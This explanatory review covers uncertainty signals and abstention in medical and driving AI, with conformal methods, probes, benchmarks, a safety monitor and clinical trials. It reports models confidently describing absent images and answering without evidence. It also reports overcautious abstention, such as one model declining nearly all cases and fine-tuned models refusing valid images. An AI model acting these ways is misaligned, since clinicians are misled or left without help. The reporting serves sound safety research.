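Having the model rate its own answer takes less computation. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compares three versions of this method on medical images. Self-Probing has the model rate its confidence from 0 to 100. P(True) shows the model its answer again and reads the probability it assigns to the answer being correct. Prompt Ensemble averages confidence over the original question and ten paraphrases, so it needs many more queries than the other two. In all three, the rating comes from the same training as the answer, so a wrong answer based on a misconception will often get a high score.

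Hidden states are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A small classifier, or probe, can learn to predict errors from them. In its simplest form it computes

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, and the weights w and the constant b come from examples of right and wrong answers. The simplest probes add very little computation for each new case, but developers must first collect labelled examples, and they need access to the model's internals. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained each of their probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs.

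A probe can in principle catch consistent errors, because its labels come from outside the model. It misses errors unlike those in its training examples, including any the labellers failed to notice. Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe of this kind did worse when its training questions differed from those in use. Probes can also learn shortcuts. One that has mostly learned which questions are easy will give an easy question a high score even if the scan shows something rare.

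*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. This avoids repeated sampling at run time and requires no correctness labels, but a probe that matches semantic entropy will also miss errors the model makes consistently.

### A conformal threshold from nine cases

None of these scores comes with an error rate, but conformal prediction can supply one using held-out, labelled calibration cases. As *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* explains, the developer starts with a finished model, chooses an error rate α, and scores each calibration case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. The developer then uses a quantile of those scores, determined by α, as the threshold.

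Suppose a hospital has nine calibration patients and accepts an error rate of 20%. Sorted from low to high, their scores are

0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.90.

The rank to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.62. For a new patient, the system lists every label whose score is at most 0.62, meaning a probability of at least 0.38.

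| New patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Neither | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | pneumonia |
| B | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 | pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | empty |

The system could report the result for patient A and abstain on the other two. The doctor can see from patient B's set which diagnoses to distinguish between, but learns from patient C's only that no label fits well enough.

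The reasoning behind the threshold does not depend on how good the model is. If the new patient is exchangeable with the other nine, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from first to tenth. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of falling at or below the eighth calibration score. In general, with n calibration cases and no tied scores, the probability that the set contains the true label lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* sets out. A poor model still meets this guarantee, but its sets are larger and therefore less useful.

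### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each case, and its coverage is how often those sets contain the correct answer. The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new cases. It does not hold for each individual patient, and it allows large differences between groups. For example, if a hospital achieves 90% coverage on 1,000 patients, the sets could contain the correct answer for 837 of 900 patients with a common skin type (93%) but only 63 of 100 with a rare one.

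Moving a system to a new hospital or city breaks the assumption of exchangeability. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2% on images from another device, against a target of 90%. The average prediction set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 labels, but not enough to maintain the target coverage. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports coverage of at most about 85% in a second group of pancreatic cancer patients, against a target of 95%, even for the versions that corrected for differences between the groups. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that a site must label data and certify again after a change of scanner, case mix or style of question. A driving company that moves to a city with different signs and weather faces the same problem.

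In a yes-or-no problem, a prediction set with both labels always contains the correct one. These ambiguous cases raise overall coverage, so single-label sets can be wrong more often than the coverage target suggests. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* treated single-label sets as answers and two-label sets as deferrals. With a 90% coverage target, only 78% of one audio model's single-label results were correct.

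A system that gives one answer or none needs a limit on selective risk instead. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, fix a list of K thresholds in advance and count the accepted calibration answers, n, and the errors among them, e, at each one. They then compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The simpler of their two formulas is

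e/n + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit, or none if every bound is too high. With 20 errors in 400 accepted answers, ten thresholds and δ = 5%, the observed error rate is 5% but the bound is 13.1%. The paper's printed algorithm leaves out K, although the proof for a chosen threshold requires it. A developer who copied the algorithm would get 11.1% here and overstate the assurance.

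### StratCP

A clinic may want both a limit on errors among the patients it acts on and useful information about the rest. StratCP, from Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, provides first the limit and then the information, without retraining the model.

The first stage selects patients for action, such as treating a brain tumour as carrying a mutation in the IDH gene. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected patients for whom the prediction is wrong. StratCP builds on conformal selection. *ACS* (2025) explains that this method's guarantee also requires exchangeable cases. In a simple form, the p-value for a new patient is (1 + number of mutation-free calibration patients who score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration patients). The method then selects the largest group of j patients whose p-values are all at most j × (false discovery rate limit) / (number of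 new patients).

Suppose there are 199 calibration patients, 50 new patients and a limit of 5%. A new patient who scores above every mutation-free calibration patient has a p-value of 1/200, or 0.005. If four new patients score this high and the rest score far lower, the four would need p-values of at most 4 × 0.05/50 = 0.004, so the method selects nobody. If five score this high, the threshold rises to 0.005 and the method selects all five. One patient's result can therefore depend on who else is in the batch, and a clinic would have to explain this.

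The second stage gives each deferred patient a prediction set. These cases are harder than average, so a threshold calibrated on all patients would make their sets too small. StratCP reruns the selection on the calibration data, keeps only the cases it would also have deferred, and calibrates the sets on those. A 95% target then applies to the deferred patients as a group. An optional step uses clinical guidelines to put related labels together, such as neighbouring stages of diabetic retinopathy.

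For IDH mutations, 4.6% of StratCP's selected calls were wrong, within the 5% limit, compared with 9.6% under standard conformal prediction. *Act or Defer*, a second paper, applies StratCP to health records, including predictions of pancreatic cancer and length of stay. It reports the largest gains on rarer and higher-stakes outcomes. The error limits still apply to groups of cases rather than to individual cases, and the calibration cases must come from the site where the clinic will use the system.

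### Missing, corrupted, contradictory and dominant inputs

A system with several inputs can use one to correct another, but it also has four more ways to fail. The simplest is a missing input. Many systems fill an empty field with a typical value, so a patient with no BNP result may be given a normal one, which can make the system more confident that the patient does not have heart failure. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* proposes that conformal sets should grow when an input is missing, in proportion to the information lost. They will not grow automatically, because a model that remains confident after the substitution still returns one label.

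A corrupted input is present but damaged, like a blurred scan, a garbled note or a camera image with glare. In *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, medical models that combine images and text gave confident wrong answers when either input was corrupted.

Contradictory inputs may each look perfect, as when a clear X-ray is filed under the wrong patient's name. Combining inputs into a single score can hide the contradiction. Suppose a simple model for a car adds the radar's and camera's raw scores for "obstacle" and converts the total to a probability. If the radar adds 3 and the camera subtracts 3, the result is 50%, the same as if neither sensor had detected anything. If the radar adds 5 and the camera subtracts 2, the result is 95%, with no indication that the sensors disagreed.

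An input dominates when the system relies on it so heavily that losing the other makes no visible difference. If the text adds 3.0 to the score and the scan adds 0.2, confidence is 96% with the scan and 95% without it. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested for this by replacing medical images with black ones, 39% of the models' correct answers stayed correct, some probably by luck. On one benchmark, none of the trained probes gave lower confidence to answers that stayed the same when unrelated photographs replaced the scan. One of those probes was trained on the contrast between real and blank images, so even a signal designed around the image may not reveal that the model did not use it.

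### Per-input, fused and disagreement signals

A developer can measure uncertainty in each input, in the combined output, or in the difference between what the inputs imply.

| Failure | Signal for each input | Signal after fusion | Disagreement between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Detects the gap directly | Rises only if the gap changes the output | Has nothing to compare |
| Corrupted | Detects damage that the check covers | Rises only if the damage changes the output | Rises if the other input is informative |
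| Contradictory | Stays low if both inputs look normal | Stays low if one input outweighs the other | Rises, but ordinary differences also raise it |
| Dominant | Detects loss of the weaker input, but not the reliance on the stronger | Usually stays low | Can reveal that the output follows one input only |

Checking each input separately often takes little computation and helps the operator find what to repair. It can also cause needless abstentions, since a blurred scan may not matter when a blood test is enough to answer the question. A signal computed after the inputs are fused accounts for which inputs matter to the answer, but it gives less help in finding the cause of a problem. Measuring disagreement requires a separate prediction from each input, and it suits a car's sensors better than a patient's records, where a normal X-ray and an abnormal blood test can both be correct.

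UMPIRE, by Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, is a signal after fusion for models that accept images, audio or video. It samples k answers to the same question and represents each by a list of numbers from the model's last layer, scaled to length 1. If the answers have different meanings, these vectors point in different directions and enclose a larger volume. Two answers at an angle θ span an area of sin θ, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The method also gives more weight to answers that the model itself considers improbable, which Lau and colleagues call incoherent. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ and p_i as the probability of answer i, the score is

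V = (1/2k) ln det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) + (a/k) Σ(1 − p_i).

The determinant measures the squared volume, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight *a* balances the two terms, and developers can set it using unlabelled questions. The second sum estimates the chance that two sampled answers differ. Five samples are usually enough. The calculation after sampling takes under a millisecond, compared with about nine seconds for semantic entropy in the same tests.

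Lau and colleagues also kept the answers the same but corrupted, blacked out or removed the image, then recomputed the UMPIRE score. The new score was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the image does contribute to it. An abstention rule would need the score to rise when a camera fails in use, and this test does not show that it does. UMPIRE also misses a wrong answer that the model repeats with high probability, because both terms of the score are then low.

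*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has only a camera and looks for disagreement between the image and the known shape of the runway. A network locates the four runway corners in the image and estimates an uncertainty σ for each coordinate. The system calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, then projects the real corners back into the image from there. It measures the disagreement by adding up the squared gaps between the predicted and projected coordinates, each divided by its σ², with a correction for having fitted the position to the same data.

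The runway's four corners give eight image coordinates. Calculating the aircraft's position and orientation takes six, which leaves two for checking. If the stated uncertainties are right, the total squared mismatch, scaled by those uncertainties, exceeds a value x with probability e^(−x/2). An alarm threshold of 13.8 would produce about one false alarm in 1,000 images. In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits the resulting corners, so the total is large and the system rejects the measurement. Entropy or stated confidence might have missed the error, since the network can be badly wrong and still output a small σ.

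The check detects errors only when they are inconsistent with one another. If all four corners shift in a way that matches another possible position of the aircraft, the gaps are zero and the system accepts a false position. Comparing a car's sensors fails in the same way when fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar.

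## How well do multimodal uncertainty signals pick out errors?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, uncertainty signals usually rate wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, but they seldom separate the two well enough to keep errors low unless the system abstains on a large share of cases. They do worst on rare diseases and damaged images. Nearly all the evidence comes from benchmarks, simulations and old patient records, and most of it covers models that newer ones have replaced.

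### Rare conditions in intensive care

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested abstention on intensive-care records from one US hospital. Its main model, MedFuse, combines a chest X-ray with measurements from the patient's electronic record to estimate the probability of each of 25 conditions. For each condition, the system abstains on the patients with the highest predictive entropy.

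They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Selective AUROC summarises the same measure over a range of abstention thresholds, counting only the patients the system keeps. It should be the higher of the two if abstention removes the hard cases, but on average it was lower for every model:

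| Model | Input | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Records | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| ResNet-34 | X-ray | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| MedFuse | Both | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| DrFuse | Both | 0.726 | 0.677 |
| MeTra | Both | 0.707 | 0.661 |

Abstention lowered MedFuse's score for 15 of the 25 conditions, all of them among the 16 rarest. Scores rose for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of training patients. The score for acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke and affected 8% of patients, fell from 0.856 to 0.560. The margins of error for individual conditions are wide, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

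MedFuse appeared well calibrated on the usual summary measure, with an average gap of only 2.08 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency. But the gap was 49.20 points among patients who had the condition, compared with 8.86 among those who did not. The average was small because most patients do not have any given rare condition, and probabilities that are too low for the sick offset probabilities that are too high for the healthy. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident about rare conditions, so the system keeps wrong predictions that it should refer. In all three multimodal models, conditions with a larger gap among the sick also had worse selective performance.

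Splitting patients by their true diagnosis, however, can make even a perfectly calibrated model look bad. One of the conditions, a group of upper respiratory diseases, affected 6.3% of patients. A model that gave every patient a 6.3% probability would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its gaps would be 93.7 points among the sick and 6.3 among the healthy. MedFuse's gaps were 92.06 and 5.53 points, mostly because it could barely tell who had the disease.

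AUROC among the kept patients can mislead too. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 50% probability of disease for 100 of 1,000 patients and 3.3% for the other 900. If it reports disease only in the first group, it makes 50 errors there and 30 in the second. Abstaining on the first group sends the highest-risk patients to a doctor, as a clinic would want, and cuts the error rate from 8% to 3.3%. But AUROC drops from 0.79 to 0.5 because all the remaining patients have the same score. The intensive-care results are therefore good evidence that these models cannot find the sick among the patients they keep, but weaker evidence that abstention raised the error rate.

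Recalibrating MedFuse by dividing its raw scores by a constant left selective AUROC at 0.705, because dividing does not change the order of the cases. Giving rare diagnoses more weight in training raised it to 0.764, although the average calibration gap grew from 2.08 to 4.88 points. A hospital choosing the version with the better average calibration would therefore have picked the one that was worse at abstaining. The improvement in selective AUROC varied by condition and was rarely statistically significant.

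### Uneven effects on groups

Abstention can also widen gaps between groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this on five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays used to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. Those patients matter most because they may not have been diagnosed yet.

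On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose at some thresholds and fell at others on the X-rays, and fell throughout on a set of celebrity portraits. Even where every group gained, some gained less than others. When a language model abstained on half of its cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. When Jones and colleagues first trained models to be about equally accurate in every group, abstention helped all the groups. This training requires group labels in the training data, which hospitals may not have.

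Abstention can also disadvantage a group by giving it fewer answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) measured this effect in three general image models (two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP). The models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with a water or land background, with the threshold set so that they answered about 80% of cases.

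When confidence was measured as the difference between the two highest raw scores, coverage in the group answered least often was 13.3 to 22.0 percentage points below the average. The score difference depended partly on whether the background suited the bird. Using the highest raw score alone reduced the coverage shortfall to between 4.0 and 6.2 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

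On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model, it was no better than adding random noise to the original signal. So a signal that is fairer on one dataset may be worse on another. These datasets contain photographs of birds and everyday objects, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to what would happen with patients. But a medical model could depend on the background in the same way if one hospital's scanner leaves a distinctive mark on its images.

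### Damaged images and mismatched pairs

Real inputs are often lower in quality than benchmark images. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* tested four medical vision-language models, which take images and text, on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs. The test used corrupted images, corrupted text and images paired with the wrong text. Performance dropped sharply, and in each of these conditions entropy was only weakly related to whether an answer was right.

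The proposed system has three possible responses, while most have two: it answers, asks for clarification if an input is corrupted, or abstains if the case itself is uncertain. A small probe of the model's hidden states ranked errors better than entropy methods, including semantic entropy, by as much as 6 to 8 AUROC points. The probe needed fewer than 500 labelled examples to adapt.

AUROC here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. How much an 8-point gain helps depends on the starting level. If AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.68, the wrong answer would still get the lower uncertainty score in about a third of comparisons between a wrong answer and a right one.

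Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, damaged images to see when a model would stop answering. They started with cases that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, answered correctly and with low entropy, then added noise or blur in steps until the image was black. The breaking point was the first step at which the rate of confident, correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of a fixed guess. At that point, MedGemma still answered instead of choosing "I don't know" in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. Some of those answers were right.

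Two other models gave almost no confident, correct answers, even on clean images. One of them, Ovis, chose "I don't know" for at least 98% of cases in two of the three datasets. It would be useless in a clinic, even though it would look very cautious if we counted only abstentions.

A probe of MedGemma's hidden states predicted whether the model would answer or abstain at the breaking point, with an AUROC of 0.895 to 0.994. A probe that predicts this behaviour well may still not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

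Whether a model abstains can depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the image. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a test on 200 skin images with the main lesion masked. A small version of MedGemma abstained on 12% of them and usually diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, on the rest. When prompted to describe the image before deciding, it abstained on 72%.

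### Missing evidence and absent images

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) provide a text-only comparison, MedAbstain, in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They took multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and a clinical question bank, and made versions with key details removed, an option to abstain added, or both. They measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets with a 90% coverage target.

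Removing essential details affected uncertainty much less than adding the abstain option did. This may partly be because the extra option gives the prediction set another label to include. Still, a doctor would expect missing facts to matter more than the format of the question. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did little to improve abstention, so the weakness does not seem to come from images alone.

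In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built a multimodal benchmark of 2,079 questions, about half of them unanswerable. They made questions unanswerable by masking or blurring the relevant part of the image, removing pages from a document, or adding contradictions. The results below are for the 553 questions on science, engineering and medicine. In these results, the "stricter prompt" is the one that spelled out consequences for wrong answers.

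| Model | Prompt | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stricter | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 | Standard | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | Stricter | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Standard | 50.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Stricter | 47.3% | 18.2% |

The stricter prompt barely reduced Claude's accuracy, so much of its failure to abstain was a default behavior that instructions could change. Having a second copy of the model check each answer made Claude abstain too often. With this check and the standard prompt, it declined 82.9% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 38.2% of the answerable ones.

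The models tended to abstain when the image or text evidence was absent, but tried to interpret it when it was degraded or contradictory. The first finding seems to conflict with *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which asked models about images in 20 categories without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described the missing images over 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

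The difference probably arises because Madhusudhan and colleagues let models reply "I don't know", while Asadi and colleagues asked the question as if the image were there. In a clinic, a failed upload would create the second situation. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of non-existent scans tended towards disease, including melanoma and heart attacks that need immediate treatment. A clinic need not rely on the model to detect a missing file, because ordinary software can do that, but a black image or another patient's scan would pass the software's check.

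Training can make models less likely to answer from a blank or wrong image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adapted ten base models to decline when the image does not support an answer. The share of cases in which they answered anyway fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer answered from blank images, and their remaining failures involved real images of the right kind but not the one the question was about. They also wrongly declined some valid images, and a clinic would have to count those refusals as extra referrals.

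### Signals compared on the same questions

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) compared uncertainty signals that need no extra training. It used 12 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and five benchmarks of questions about general images. The coverage column gives the largest share of questions a model can answer with an error rate of at most 20%.

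| Signal | AUROC for errors | Coverage at 20% error | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy in the answer | 0.60 | 22% | 1× |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 28% | 1× |
| Highest token entropy in a second, more random answer | 0.67 | 36% | 2× |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.71 | 41% | 11× |
| P(True), the model's rating of its own answer | 0.71 | 45% | 2× |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 0.74 | 46% | 11× |

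Kernel language entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of fixed groups. On average, the models answered 61% of questions correctly. With a perfect signal, a model of that accuracy could answer about 76% of questions at a 20% error rate, and even the best signal falls about 30 percentage points short of that coverage. That error rate is far too high for most medical uses, and Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment.

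The best signal depended on the length of the answer. On short answers, token entropy did nearly as well as any method if the developer measured it on a second answer generated with more randomness. Models usually generate answers with little randomness, which pushes most token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and entropy close to zero. On multiple-choice questions, ten sampled answers fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, so semantic entropy also had little variation to measure. Sampling did better on long answers, except in the largest models, where P(True) scored 0.76 and kernel language entropy, a sampling method, scored 0.72.

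Choosing between token entropy and P(True) based on answer length gave an AUROC of 0.74 and 48% coverage, using twice the computation of a single answer. The choice of signal matters for a radiology system that both picks a diagnosis from a list and writes a report, because one signal is unlikely to suit both outputs.

### Driving

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that checks a car's planned path before the car follows it. A vision-language model receives the front camera image with the path drawn on it and judges whether the path would lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. The monitor adjusts its threshold based on similar past scenes and calibrates safe and unsafe cases separately, because unsafe ones are rarer. The target was to catch 90% of unsafe paths.

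The test used two small open models, Qwen and Cosmos, on 15,321 frames from the CARLA driving simulator, 2,489 of them unsafe. Without the monitor, Qwen caught 4.6% of the unsafe paths and Cosmos 39.1%. With it, they caught 89.6% and 88.4%, but also raised false alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of safe frames. About three in four of Qwen's alarms were false, even though the scenarios featured sudden braking, pedestrians on the road and walls. At these rates, if only one frame in 1,000 were unsafe, about one in 580 of Qwen's alarms would be genuine.

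A car cannot stop at every such alarm. Marques and colleagues suggest a different response to alarms from frames where the monitor could not rule out either "safe" or "unsafe". Slowing down would be an obvious choice. The evidence is weaker than the number of frames implies, because all the data came from 90 simulated drives and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

This monitor uses a single camera, so it cannot show how well uncertainty works when sensors disagree. Research on sensor fusion often measures whether the combined system keeps working when an input fails. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of camera features and gives unreliable ones less weight than lidar. When sensors failed, its score for labelling objects and surfaces in a 3D scene fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a strong alternative. *RAF* (2026) makes a similar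 estimate for each pixel of the camera image. The resulting maps marked the parts that bad weather had spoiled, but the paper leaves estimating the reliability of lidar and radar to later work.

*Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (2025) adds errors of known size, such as 0.2 or 0.5 metres in an object's position, to detections in 150 real driving scenes. The test is controlled, but small position errors are much easier to handle than a pedestrian whom every sensor misses. Better fusion makes a car safer by reducing the number of errors, but a remote-assistance system needs a score that is high when the fused result is still wrong. A drop of 1.2 points instead of 5 does not measure how well a score identifies those remaining errors.

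### Perception errors in the strongest models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the strongest available in late 2026. Its 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them, are easy for most people. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use.

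The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants in a family correctly four times in a row for only 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

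Kelly and colleagues did not test an uncertainty signal, but their figures give a rough idea of how many errors repeated sampling could reveal. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, was wrong on 31.3% of single tries, and it would get 16.4% of questions wrong on all four tries. About half of its errors would therefore be on questions that get a mix of right and wrong answers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the two figures are 2.2% and 2.1%, so nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. If it also repeats the same wrong answer, semantic entropy will miss almost all of these errors.

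Asking a different model may help less than it seems, because models tended to fail on the same questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models also expressed doubt inconsistently in their answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Nobody labelled the correct answers for doubt, so it is unclear from these figures whether expressed doubt was a useful warning.

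### Poor signals, poor models or poor tests

There is good evidence that the signals themselves limit error detection. Seifi and colleagues found that average AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across signals but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models, so the choice of signal mattered more. A model's hidden states can also contain useful information that is missing from its stated answers. When Marques and colleagues replaced a probe of Qwen's hidden states with the model's own "safe" or "unsafe" probabilities, false alarms rose from 51.8% to 95.6% of safe frames.

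Part of the problem is that models sometimes answer without evidence. A threshold on stated confidence can't help much if a model describes a missing scan as fluently as a real one. Training and prompting have large effects on this behaviour, which suggests that developers can change it, though with some needless abstentions.

Some of the benchmarks are also flawed. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their benchmark accuracy with the images removed. A small text-only model, trained on one chest X-ray benchmark without its images, beat radiologists on that benchmark by more than ten percentage points. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) likewise finds that medical benchmarks can do little to distinguish real images from blank ones. Such a benchmark can penalise a good uncertainty signal. If the image is blank and the model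 guesses correctly from the text, the benchmark counts a high uncertainty score as a mistake, although a doctor would want the warning.

Of these results, only Kelly and colleagues' cover the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude 4.5 models date from 2025, and the medical and driving studies mostly used much smaller models. Newer models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors are not necessarily easier to detect. Token entropy and hidden-state probes also require access to a model's internals, which companies selling closed models often withhold. Their customers may have only repeated sampling and stated confidence, which ranked errors poorly in the open models.

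## What has happened when medical AI passes uncertain cases to clinicians?

Several medical AI systems that abstain on uncertain cases have performed well in practice. But most studies tested a whole product, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from abstaining. The clearest test of abstention itself used written cases instead of live patients. In that test, clinicians diagnosed less accurately when they saw a model's worst predictions. Hiding those predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then missed more treatments than they did without any AI.

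### A Swedish trial that routed women by risk

The strongest trial is in breast screening. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard practice or AI-supported reading.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists always saw the score, and for scores of 8 or higher they could also see marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of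 risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI support would cause at most 20% more interval cancers, and the result met that limit because the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, AI support cut the number of readings by 44.3%.

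A predicted cancer probability of 99% means high risk but little uncertainty. In screening, though, high risk and uncertainty overlap because cancer is rare. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which the top tenth of risk scores contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening. At the trial's detection rate of 6.1 per 1,000, only about one woman in 18 in that tenth would have a cancer that screening finds. When probabilities are this low, higher risk usually means higher entropy.

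A model may give a low risk score to an image unlike any it was trained on. The Swedish procedure, which routes by risk, would then assign one reader, while a rule that routes by uncertainty would assign two. The trial also did not test any other form of abstention. Every examination in the AI group was meant to get a score, a radiologist read every one, and the control group had no AI. The results therefore apply to the whole product, including the scores, the marks and the routing.

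### 259 clinicians and a near-ideal deferral rule

Jabbour and colleagues isolated the effect of abstention in an experiment that recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. About three-quarters were doctors, and the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had contributed, and chose treatments.

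The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all the model's predictions. The other 134 saw a deferral message in place of 28 predictions, which Jabbour and colleagues had picked by hand, knowing the true diagnoses. The model was right on 10% of those 28 and on 91% of the 107 that everyone saw. No signal in the benchmark tests separated right from wrong answers nearly this well, so the experiment shows how clinicians respond when the deferral rule is about as good as it could be.

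These are the results for the 28 predictions. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the result without AI.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56%* | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53%* | 58% |
| Disease diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43%* | 21% |
| Disease missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 38% | 53%* | 40% |

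Wrong predictions clearly did harm, mostly by leading clinicians to diagnose and treat diseases patients did not have. With deferral, none of the five results in the table differed significantly from those without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments, which the table leaves out, rose by a statistically significant 35% compared with no AI. Each significance test compared one condition with the cases without AI, so none directly tested the gap between 56% and 64%.

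On the 107 cases where predictions remained visible under deferral, diagnostic accuracy rose significantly, from 80% without AI to 85% with every prediction shown and 86% with deferral. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of roughly 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with deferral.

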